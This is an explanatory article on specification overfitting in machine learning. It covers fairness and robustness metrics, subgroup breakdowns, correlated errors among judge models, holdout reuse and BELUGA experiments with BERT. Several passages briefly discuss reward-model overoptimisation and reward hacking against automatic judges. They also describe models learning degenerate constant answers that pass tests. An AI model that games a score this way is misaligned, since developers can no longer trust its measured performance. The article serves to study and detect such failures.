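# Detecting overfitting to metrics with several metrics and subgroup results

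## What it means to overfit a specification metric

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right among those not used to train it. Many uses have other requirements too. A bank may want its credit model to treat men and women fairly, and a website may want its abusive-comment filter to keep working when somebody misspells a slur. Nobody can measure fairness or robustness (steady performance when the input changes) directly, so developers train and compare models using metrics that capture only part of each requirement. Raising a model's score on such a metric can happen without improving the rest of the requirement. It can also make the model worse at its main job, or worse for some group of people or cases. Researchers call this failure specification overfitting. Developers can notice it by reading several metrics together and breaking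 results down by subgroup, which is any part of the test data that shares a property, such as the applicant's sex or the comment's topic.

### From a requirement to a score

Social scientists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they study things nobody can observe, such as intelligence and social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their vocabulary to software. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe, and a measurement model uses assumptions to link it to things people can observe. For example, many US school districts estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. This assumes that test scores fully capture good teaching and that a pupil's score depends only on present and past teachers. When such an assumption fails, the score no longer measures the construct accurately. People also disagree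 about what fairness is, so two fairness metrics can conflict without either being faulty, because they measure different ideals.

A specification metric is a score that stands in for a requirement. School tests are a familiar example of what can happen when people work to raise such a score. In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. The requirement was that children should read and calculate better, the state test was the specification metric, and these consequences created the pressure to optimise it. Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no such consequences.

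Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the two tests. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. For comparison, reading scores in small and large classes differed by about 0.25 standard deviations in a Tennessee study. The gap between white and black pupils shrank on the state test but grew slightly on the national one.

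Texas's scores on the national test did not fall, so the state shows an inflated gain rather than clear harm. Klein and colleagues did not know the cause. They thought it plausible that schools were spending much class time on the state test's question types, which changed little from year to year. They also suspected that the test was too easy for some pupils, which would narrow the gap artificially. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, later found that differences in skills and format between the two tests explained the fourth graders' extra gain, but not the trend among eighth graders. Across the country, the discrepancy has been modest in recent years. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that from 2009 to 2024 state scores outpaced national ones by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, and that the two trends correlated at between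 0.74 and 0.83. A score under pressure can therefore be somewhat inflated and still be quite informative.

### Kinds of metric and kinds of optimisation

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published in the 2025 volume of *Artificial Intelligence Review*) was the first paper to define the failure for AI systems. It begins by sorting specification metrics by their inputs.

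An example-based metric is the model's score on a set of inputs assembled to test the requirement. People write these inputs by hand, generate them from templates or with another model, select them from existing data, or create them by perturbation, which means slightly altering ordinary cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes a typical perturbation test, which adds typos to a sentence and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The altered sentences don't need labels because the test compares the model's predictions before and after the change.

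Metrics based on a formula need no extra cases. They apply a different calculation to predictions that the model has made anyway. Demographic parity, a common fairness metric, compares how often two groups receive a positive prediction. For a credit model it is the difference

P(loan granted | group A) − P(loan granted | group B),

and the ideal value is zero. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison but counts only the applicants who would in fact repay.

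A useless model can score perfectly on either kind of metric. A comment filter that gives every comment the same label is perfectly stable under typos, and a bank that refuses every applicant has perfect demographic parity. Developers therefore also need the task metric, the main measure of performance, which is usually accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data.

Developers can optimise a specification metric directly or indirectly. In direct optimisation, they train on the metric itself or on data similar to its test data. They might add a fairness metric's formula to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), or train on examples from the same pool as the test cases. In indirect optimisation, they work on another property that they expect to be related to the metric. For instance, to protect an image classifier against deliberate attacks, they can penalise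 it during training for reacting sharply to small changes in the image, without using the robustness metric's formula. Direct optimisation seems more likely to fit the metric's quirks, though this distinction alone does not establish that.

Roth and colleagues reserve a further label, "no optimization", for work that only compares models which nobody tuned to the metric. But if a team trains twenty models without considering typos and then releases the one with the best typo score, it has still selected on that score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that selection alone is enough to separate a measure from its goal, because the winning model ranks first partly through real quality and partly through measurement noise. A metric is therefore optimised if developers try to raise it, whether in training or in choosing among models, and held-out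 if they use it only for checking.

### The definition and its neighbours

Specification overfitting, as Roth and colleagues define it, occurs when a strategy for optimising a specification improves the optimised metric but degrades the task metric or another specification metric.

The definition requires performance to get worse somewhere, so a gain that merely fails to spread does not qualify. This rules out the Texas reading scores. It may also rule out a 2025 finding by Pyatkin and colleagues, which *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites as a precedent for its own work. Using a test called IFBench, they found that language models overfitted to the small set of checkable instructions they were trained on and did poorly on new ones. This is narrow learning, and it counts as specification overfitting only if the models handled the new instructions better before the training than after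 it.

The optimisation must also cause the loss, so the evidence has to include a comparison with the same system before the optimisation or without it. In Texas, the racial gap narrowed on the state test and widened on the national one, but nobody has shown that the pressure on the state test caused the widening.

The definition is perhaps too broad in one respect, because it sets no minimum size for the loss and makes no exception for a loss that developers knowingly accept. A hospital might give up half a point of accuracy for a large gain in fairness and consider the trade worthwhile, yet this would still be specification overfitting under the definition. It seems best to read the term as identifying a loss that someone has to weigh against the gain.

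Specification overfitting is related to several older ideas but differs from each. A model that overfits in the ordinary sense has learnt the noise in its training data and does badly on fresh cases, whereas a model that overfits a specification metric can still score well on fresh cases of the kind that the metric uses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly distinguishes overfitting from "over-optimization", the excessive use of an outside signal such as a reward. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how one training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently in use, even if nobody has optimised a second metric. Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",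 concerns the link between a measure and the true goal, while specification overfitting concerns damage that shows up in other measures.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the law. Further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal in the weak form and harmful to it in the strong form. Specification overfitting is the closest thing to the strong form that an evaluation can observe, because it cannot observe the goal itself.

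### Four classes of evaluation

Whether anybody notices the damage depends on which figures they look at, and Roth and colleagues sort evaluations into four classes on that basis.

An evaluation falls under *no overfitting analysis* if it reports at most one specification metric and one task metric. The label is a little harsh, because the two metrics do catch complete failure. For example, a filter that gives every comment the same label would have perfect stability but poor accuracy. But the two metrics can't reveal a loss in a specification that nobody measured, and they can miss a large loss on rare cases if a small gain on common cases offsets it in the average.

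*Cross-specification analysis* reports at least two specification metrics. They may measure two versions of the same requirement, such as robustness against two types of attack. If one then rises while the other falls, the model has probably adapted to the test rather than to the requirement. If the metrics represent different requirements, the analysis can show when improving one has worsened another. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives similar advice to builders of search engines who tune their systems to a single language model's grades. It recommends using several complementary metrics and keeping relevance labels made by people. However, cross-specification analysis does not break down the task score, and its definition does not require the evaluator to report one.

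*Task performance analysis* provides that breakdown by looking past the single task score. Evaluators may run the model on additional test sets for the same task. They may also split the test data into subgroups and score each one, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. A common summary is the worst-group score, the model's score on the subgroup where it does worst. Such an analysis catches losses that an average conceals, but only if evaluators have thought of the right subgroups and know which cases belong to each. Getting these group labels can be hard. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which proposes a way to raise worst-group performance, addresses the problem that labelling a whole training set by group can be extremely expensive. The ordinary test data may also contain few typos and no dialect, in which case no breakdown of them will reveal a loss of robustness to either.

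*Comprehensive overfitting analysis* combines the two approaches. Roth and colleagues found it in only two of the 74 papers they surveyed. One of these, by Pfohl and colleagues, evaluates models that predict the risk of cardiovascular disease. It reports a fairness metric and also estimates the benefit of the resulting treatment decisions separately by sex, race, ethnicity and existing illness. Even an evaluation this thorough covers only the metrics and subgroups that the researchers chose to include.

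### An invented example

In this invented example, a housing association uses a model to sort tenants' messages into urgent and not urgent. The test set has 1,000 messages, 900 of common kinds and 100 of rare kinds. The developers notice that typos can change the model's output, so they define a specification metric called stability under typos, which is the percentage of messages whose output stays the same after a small program inserts a few typos. The model scores 70. The developers then optimise directly for the metric by using the same program to make extra training messages and retraining the model. The score rises to 88.

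Before the retraining, the model got 90% of the 900 common messages and 80% of the 100 rare ones right (810 + 80 = 890). Afterwards it got 92% and 62% right (828 + 62 = 890). Overall accuracy stayed at 89% because the model got 18 more common messages right and 18 fewer rare ones. Since the groups differ in size, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on common messages and fell by 18 on rare ones. Stability under dialect spelling, a related metric not used in the training, fell from 72 to 60.

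| Class of evaluation | Specification metrics it reports | Task results it reports | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overfitting analysis | Typos 70 → 88 | All messages 89% → 89% | The model is more robust, at no cost |
| Cross-specification analysis | Typos 70 → 88; dialect 72 → 60 | All messages 89% → 89% | The gain is confined to typos, and dialect writers are worse off |
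| Task performance analysis | Typos 70 → 88 | All messages 89% → 89%; common 90% → 92%; rare 80% → 62% | The model is more robust to typos but much worse on rare messages |
| Comprehensive overfitting analysis | Typos 70 → 88; dialect 72 → 60 | All messages 89% → 89%; common 90% → 92%; rare 80% → 62% | Both losses are visible |

Every figure in the top row is correct, but a manager who saw only that row would release the model. Developers who saw only the dialect figure might add dialect spellings to the training data and never learn about the rare messages. If they saw only the subgroup figures, they might collect more rare messages and release a model that dialect writers cannot rely on.

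The fall in dialect stability is enough to make this specification overfitting by the definition. The fall in accuracy on rare messages counts only if we treat that accuracy as a separate metric, because the task metric, accuracy over all 1,000 messages, has not changed. That seems fair, since Roth and colleagues include performance on different subpopulations among the measures of robustness.

The developers should not blame the typo training yet. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for the random seed can score alike on ordinary test data but differently on tests of this sort. The developers should therefore retrain several times with the typo messages and several times without them, then compare the two sets of models. If they then trained on dialect spellings as well, dialect stability would become an optimised metric, and they would need a new held-out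 metric to check the result.

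## Why a second metric or a subgroup breakdown can show what one score hides

In the invented example, part of the rise in the typo score may be better handling of misspelt messages, and part may be a closer fit to the typos that one small program makes. The score alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from each. A second metric can help, but how much depends on how far its errors differ from the typo score's.

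### Selecting on one metric and checking with another

Suppose developers choose among many candidate models. Each model has a true value V, meaning how well it meets the requirement, and a score M on the optimised metric. The score equals the true value plus an error:

M = V + E

V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The error, E, includes everything that changes the score without changing the true value, V, such as luck with the test cases and lasting quirks of the metric.

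If the developers pick a model with M = m, its expected true value is m/2. A high score can come from a high true value or from a favourable error, and since both vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an automatic score, gives the general rule that the true value's share of the score is the variance of the true value divided by the total variance. With a more precise metric that had an error variance of 0.25, the expected true value would be 0.8m.

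The developers cannot observe V, but they can also score the chosen model on a held-out metric, M2 = V + E2. Let E2 be standard normal and independent of V, and let r be its correlation with E. Among models that score m, the expected value of E is m/2, so the expected value of E2 is rm/2. This gives

expected M2 = m/2 + rm/2 = (1 + r)m/2

expected gap between the scores = m − (1 + r)m/2 = (1 − r)m/2

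At r = 0 the gap is 0.5m, the amount by which the optimised metric overstates the true value. At r = 0.8 the overstatement is still 0.5m, but the gap is only 0.1m, so the developers see a fifth of the overstatement. At r = 1 there is no gap. A second metric that resembles the optimised one is therefore a poor check, however good it is in other respects.

These are averages, and a single comparison can easily mislead. When m = 2 and r = 0, the held-out score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so roughly one selected model in five will score higher on the held-out metric than on the optimised one. At r = 0.8, the proportion is more than one in three. Developers get a clearer signal if they average the gap over several selected models. To interpret the gap, they also need to put both metrics on a common scale, as the Texas researchers did by expressing both tests' gains in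 standard deviations.

### How independent are real metrics?

Several recent papers have measured error correlations among judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. If r were 0.39 in the model above, the expected gap would be about 0.3m, or about 60% of the overstatement. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli measured whether labels were right or wrong on a fixed set of items, and nobody was selecting models on the results.

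Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, but agreement among nine independent judges would make the label nearly certain. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with a cheaper and faster kind, and found that their errors were correlated too.

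Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that comparing judges with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. If an answer were slightly worse than assumed and every judge overrated it by that difference, the scores would be the same, so they cannot distinguish the two situations. Checking the judges' answers for contradictions has the same weakness, because a shared error that is internally consistent produces none, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

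Evaluators therefore need an outside anchor, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer. The anchor will also have errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in it looks the same as an error common to all the judges. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this problem in theory, but they can be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two anchor models whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths word problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where it's unclear which model, if either, measured quality.

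### A gap shows inflation, a fall shows harm

In the model above, a higher M always means a higher expected V. A gap between the two metrics is evidence that the gain is inflated, as it was for Texas reading scores, but not that anything got worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly notes that if independent noise were the only problem, the true value would always rise with the score. In the paper's experiments, the more trusted score eventually fell, so independent noise can't have been the only problem.

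One possibility is that the error and the true value pull against each other. Imagine an essay grader that rewards length, and writers who can add length only by padding. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When both are normally distributed, their result implies that the expected goal at a score of m is

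(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If the goal varies more than the error, this is always positive, and optimising the metric still helps. But take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The expected goal is then −0.25m, so it gets worse as the score improves. A held-out metric whose error is unrelated to the goal and to the optimised metric's error would fall by the same 0.25m on average.

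Rare but very large errors in the score can do even more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Very high scores then come almost entirely from very large errors, so the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises without limit.

A third possibility is that the metric works over the usual range of cases but fails outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data used to build the metric, the metric will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer improves them.

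A fall in the held-out metric is more serious than a gap, and it can be noticed without putting the metrics on a common scale. In the basic model, with its equal variances, the expected value of M2 cannot fall; even at r = −1 it stays flat. So a fall that persists over repeated measurements means that the basic model does not apply. Most likely the true value fell, but the held-out metric may instead have a quirk that lowers the optimised model's score.

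### Losses inside an average

A subgroup breakdown uses the same metric but reports a separate score for each group instead of one average. If a group makes up a share w of the test data and its score falls by d points, an average gain of only wd/(1 − w) points on the other cases keeps the overall score unchanged. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, a gain of about half a point elsewhere can hide a 50-point loss. Losses in small groups are therefore the easiest to overlook, though these groups' scores are also the most exposed to sampling error.

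Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time can still miss a great deal. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier that gives a positive prediction to black men and white women only. The positive rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
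| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex while never giving black women or white men a positive prediction. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Training that penalises only the gap between races and the gap between sexes would not prevent it. This example is deliberately extreme, but the problem also occurs with real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the constraint for each attribute while violating it substantially for combinations of attributes.

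Checking every combination of attributes is hard because ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed grows quite slowly with the number of attributes, but that finding the worst-treated group takes an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. They also found that ordinary learning algorithms do this search well enough on real data.

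A more basic objection to looking at every conceivable group is that any imperfect classifier has an accuracy of zero on the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues say that demanding fairness for a group defined after seeing the results would amount to "overfitting" the fairness constraint. They therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can define.

Their measure of unfairness also multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population. This stops tiny groups from dominating the result, but it can hide large disparities in small groups. With a limit of 0.025, a group that makes up 5% of the population could have a positive rate 50 percentage points away from the average and still pass. Checking the unweighted disparities as well would reveal such gaps.

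### Metrics that have to disagree

Two metrics can also diverge when nobody has overfitted anything. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because four quantities are tied together:

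FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders not labelled high-risk, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

A classifier that predicts reoffending can have a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, yet have different false positive rates. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the classifier correctly labels 400 of them high-risk. At a precision of 0.8, these 400 come with 100 false alarms among the 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 0.20. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, 200 people reoffend and the classifier correctly labels 160 of them high-risk, with 40 false alarms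 among the 800 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 0.05. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

If the false positive rate had to be 0.05 in both groups, keeping precision at 0.8 would mean missing 80% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, instead of 20%. Keeping the false negative rate at 0.2 would require precision in that group to rise to 0.94, so a high-risk label would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups.

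In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, the recidivism rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. By the identity, if precision and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The observed ratio was higher, partly because the false negative rate was lower for black defendants.

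Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions for scores that give a probability. First, a score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. Second, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in every group, and third, so should people who do not have it. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method can approximately meet them only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

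If developers equalise precision across groups and then find unequal false positive rates, the inequality may be a result of arithmetic rather than overfitting. In that case, no better training procedure could remove the conflict, and somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The identity also shows that adding metrics doesn't always add information. Evaluators who know the base rate, precision and false negative rate in each group can already calculate the false positive rate.

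### How a held-out metric loses its value

A held-out metric works as a check only while developers do not act on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by generating 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy on new cases of this kind. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the label in the training data and kept only those that showed the same relation in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out cases. Each check seemed sensible, but using the held-out data to choose attributes had in effect made it training data.

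Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. If the training and held-out scores are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false result, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points.

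Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) deals with the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team can cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that happen to score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. Its leaderboard score rises, but its predictions remain worthless on new cases. Under the Ladder method, the organiser publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so the team learns little from small random fluctuations.

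Reusing held-out data doesn't always do much harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on the competition website Kaggle. Scores on the public test cases differed from scores on the cases reserved for the final ranking by no more than random splitting would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use held-out data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect already following the Ladder.

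Both remedies protect against luck with a particular set of test cases, but they don't correct a lasting quirk of the metric. For example, a million new messages with typos from the housing association's program would still contain only the kinds of typo that program produces.

For such quirks, the M = V + E model shows what developers gain and lose by using the second metric in selection. Suppose they select on the average of M and M2, with r = 0. The average has a smaller error than either metric, so they can choose better models. A model with an average of a has an expected true value of two-thirds of a, rather than the half expected when selecting on M alone. But both metrics now have an expected value of a, so the expected gap between them is zero even though a third of the score is still inflation. Only another metric that played no part in the selection could reveal that inflation.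 Developers may well decide that the better selection is worth losing the warning, as long as they stop describing the second metric as an independent check.

### Averages and Pareto comparisons

Averaging metrics can also hide the conflicts that a second metric was supposed to reveal. In the invented example, the average of typo stability and dialect stability rose from 71 to 74. A manager who saw only this "robustness score" would have seen a modest improvement and not known that dialect stability had fallen by 12 points.

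A Pareto comparison considers each metric separately. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Neither the retrained model nor the old one dominates the other, so the conflict between the metrics stays visible. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means accepting a worse result on one metric for a better result on another.

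Kearns and colleagues drew such a frontier for a classifier that predicts which of 1,994 US communities have high rates of violent crime. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong for 30% of them. The frontier ran from an error of about 21% with no measured unfairness to an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 on their size-weighted measure, with many options in between. They calculated these figures on the training data, so the figures illustrate the method but are less reliable as predictions of performance on new communities.

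The frontier also helps show whether a loss on some metric was necessary. The loss was avoidable if another available model beats the optimised model on one metric and matches it on the rest. If there is no such model, the loss may reflect a real trade-off, or a better model may not have been tried yet. The frontier becomes less useful as the number of metrics grows, because almost every model will then be best on one of them.

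Averaging makes more sense when several metrics are noisy measures of the same thing. Even then, it removes only the errors that the metrics do not share. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error as

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

where σ² is the error variance of a single judge. For nine independent judges, 11% of the variance would remain. At the correlation that Kohli measured, 46% remains, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave 39%. This may be why Kohli's panel was barely more accurate than its best member on one dataset and less accurate on two others.

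Afrin and Shihab had somewhat better results in a test where judges picked the best of 32 answers to each maths problem. Averaging the scores of five judges, instead of using a single judge, raised the share of correct picks by about 3 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated quality. More elaborate weighting schemes did not reliably pick better answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

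### Joint patterns and their explanations

When metrics move in different directions, overfitting is one possible explanation. The divergence may also reflect a real trade-off, like the one between fairness metrics when base rates differ between groups. Or it may be noise, which developers can check for by retraining with new random seeds and testing on fresh cases.

A change in score may also come from a bias in the evaluator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own provider. The change may therefore reflect how closely a model's mistakes match the judge's. Human labels on a sample of the answers can help check whether it does.

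The last rival explanation is distribution shift, a change in the kind of cases that the model or metric handles. If developers tested the old model on last year's messages and the new model on this year's, the difference in scores may come from the messages. Scoring both models on the same cases rules this out. A subtler shift occurs when optimisation changes the model's answers so much that the metric is no longer reliable for them, as in the example of answer length.

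| Pattern | Overfitting reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised metric up, related metric flat | The gain is inflated or narrow, but nothing shows harm | Noise hides a small gain; the related metric measures something else; the judge for the optimised metric favours the new style; the related test uses unfamiliar cases |
| Optimised metric up, related metric down | Specification overfitting, if the optimisation caused the fall | The two metrics conflict by arithmetic or in practice; noise; the judge for the related metric penalises the new style; the related test cases changed |
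| Task metric flat, one subgroup down | Gains on common cases hide a loss on rare ones | A real trade-off between groups; noise, especially in a small group or the worst of many; biased labels for that group; a change in the group's cases |
| Everything up | No visible overfitting, and a real improvement is likely | A trade-off with something unmeasured; a lucky run; an error that all the metrics share; easier test cases |

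## Experiments that train on some tests and evaluate on others

A held-out metric is most useful when its errors differ from those of the optimised metric. Researchers can get such a metric by sorting a collection of tests by the behaviour each one checks, training a model on some kinds of test and evaluating it on the others. Hidden tests for coding agents use the same idea. If researchers also test the model before training, they can tell whether its results on the untrained kinds rose, stayed level or fell.

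### How BELUGA holds tests back

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called BELUGA. It needs a test suite with three levels. A test case pairs an input with the behaviour the model should show. Cases that check the same narrow behaviour form a functionality, such as recognising that negating a positive statement makes it negative. Related functionalities form a class, such as negation, robustness or fairness.

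There are also three types of test. A minimum functionality test has a correct answer. An invariance test, such as the earlier one with typos, checks that an irrelevant change doesn't alter the answer. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Luz de Araujo and Roth used the CheckList suites for three tasks: deciding whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and finding the words in a passage that answer a question. For each task they also had an ordinary dataset, which supplied the task metric. The procedure runs as follows:

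1. Train a model on the ordinary data only, then measure its task score and its pass rate on the suite. This is the baseline.
2. Train on some cases from every functionality and measure the pass rate on other cases from the same functionalities. The cases are new to the model but their kinds are not, so this is the "seen" score.
3. Leave one functionality out of the training and measure the pass rate on that functionality. Repeat this for each functionality in turn and average the results.
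4. Do the same with whole classes left out, and then with whole test types left out.

A summary score, G, combines the average pass rate s with the task score t:

G = 2st / (s + t)

G is the harmonic mean of the pass rate and the task score, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For a pass rate of 90 and a task score of 4, the ordinary average is 47, but G is less than 8.

### Results for BERT

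The experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards, so the figures are history, although the design is still useful. In the simplest version, the researchers trained BERT on the task data and then on the suite alone. They published the average pass rates in a chart, and anyone can also work them out from G and the task score by solving the formula for s:

s = Gt / (2t − G)

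For the seen functionalities in reading comprehension, G was 7.33 and t was 3.82, so s = 28.0/0.31, or about 90%. Because the published scores are rounded, s could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%. The other pass rates in the table come from the same formula.

| Tests | Sentiment: G | Sentiment: pass rate | Reading: G | Reading: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no suite training) | 72.94 | 61% | 67.58 | 56% |
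| Seen functionalities | 90.31 | 100% | 7.33 | 90% |
| Unseen functionalities | 86.58 | 91% | 7.04 | 45% |
| Unseen classes | 80.95 | 80% | 6.86 | 34% |
| Unseen test types | 65.98 | 55% | 6.60 | 24% |

In reading comprehension, exact match (the share of questions for which the model picks exactly the reference answer) fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Meanwhile, the pass rate on the seen tests rose from 56% to about 90%, so developers who looked only at that rate would have missed that the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer ordinary questions.

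G can also hide a loss in accuracy. In sentiment analysis, G for unseen classes was eight points above the baseline even though accuracy on film reviews had dropped from 91.74% to 82.34%. That drop counts as specification overfitting under the definition, regardless of G, so readers need the pass rate and the task score separately. Accuracy fell least on the third task, comparing questions, where it went from 91.28% to 89.36%.

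Some models learned what Luz de Araujo and Roth call degenerate solutions. One sentiment model was trained only on invariance and directional tests, most of which a model can pass by never changing its answer. It labelled 95% of the film reviews negative, although only 47% were. On the minimum functionality tests, it labelled fewer than 1% of the cases negative, although 43% were. Some reading models answered ordinary questions and invariance tests with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. They still answered the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly, which explains how their pass rate could be so high when they were nearly useless at answering ordinary questions.

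Mixing task data into the second stage of training recovered much of the lost performance. Exact match in reading comprehension rose back to 83.41, and accuracy on film reviews to 90.83%. The pass rate on seen classes in reading was about 97%, so adding the task data did not lower it. But the pass rate on unseen classes was about 51%, still five points below the baseline.

The collapse also depended on the training method. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried eight methods of training on the suite alone, and three of them kept exact match above 83. One of the three adjusted only the network's final layer. Two standard protections against ordinary overfitting, stronger weight penalties and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), left exact match below 2.

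### Limited coverage or overfitting?

A sceptic could say that poor results on unseen tests show only that the suite has limited coverage, since there is no reason to expect training on typos to improve how a model handles pronouns.

Specification overfitting requires a loss, so the objection is right whenever the unseen score stays at or above the baseline. In sentiment analysis, the pass rate was 91% on unseen functionalities and 80% on unseen classes, against 61% before training on the suite. The model had learnt things that carried over, and it fell short of 100% because of limited coverage. But limited coverage cannot explain a model getting worse at something it could already do. In reading comprehension, all three unseen pass rates were below the baseline of 56%, and in sentiment analysis the pass rate on unseen test types was also below the baseline.

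One pair of functionalities shows how training can cause such a loss. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model that trains on only one of these patterns can learn to give every pair of this shape the same label and then get the other pattern entirely wrong. Leaving out the whole class, and so both patterns, gave a higher score than leaving out a single functionality because it also removed the misleading examples.

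A model may fall below the baseline because it adapted to quirks of the tests, or because further training on any unfamiliar text can make a model forget some of what it knew. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train another copy for just as long on unrelated text. The constant answers in the BELUGA experiments do suggest adaptation, since a model that always gives the same answer passes invariance tests.

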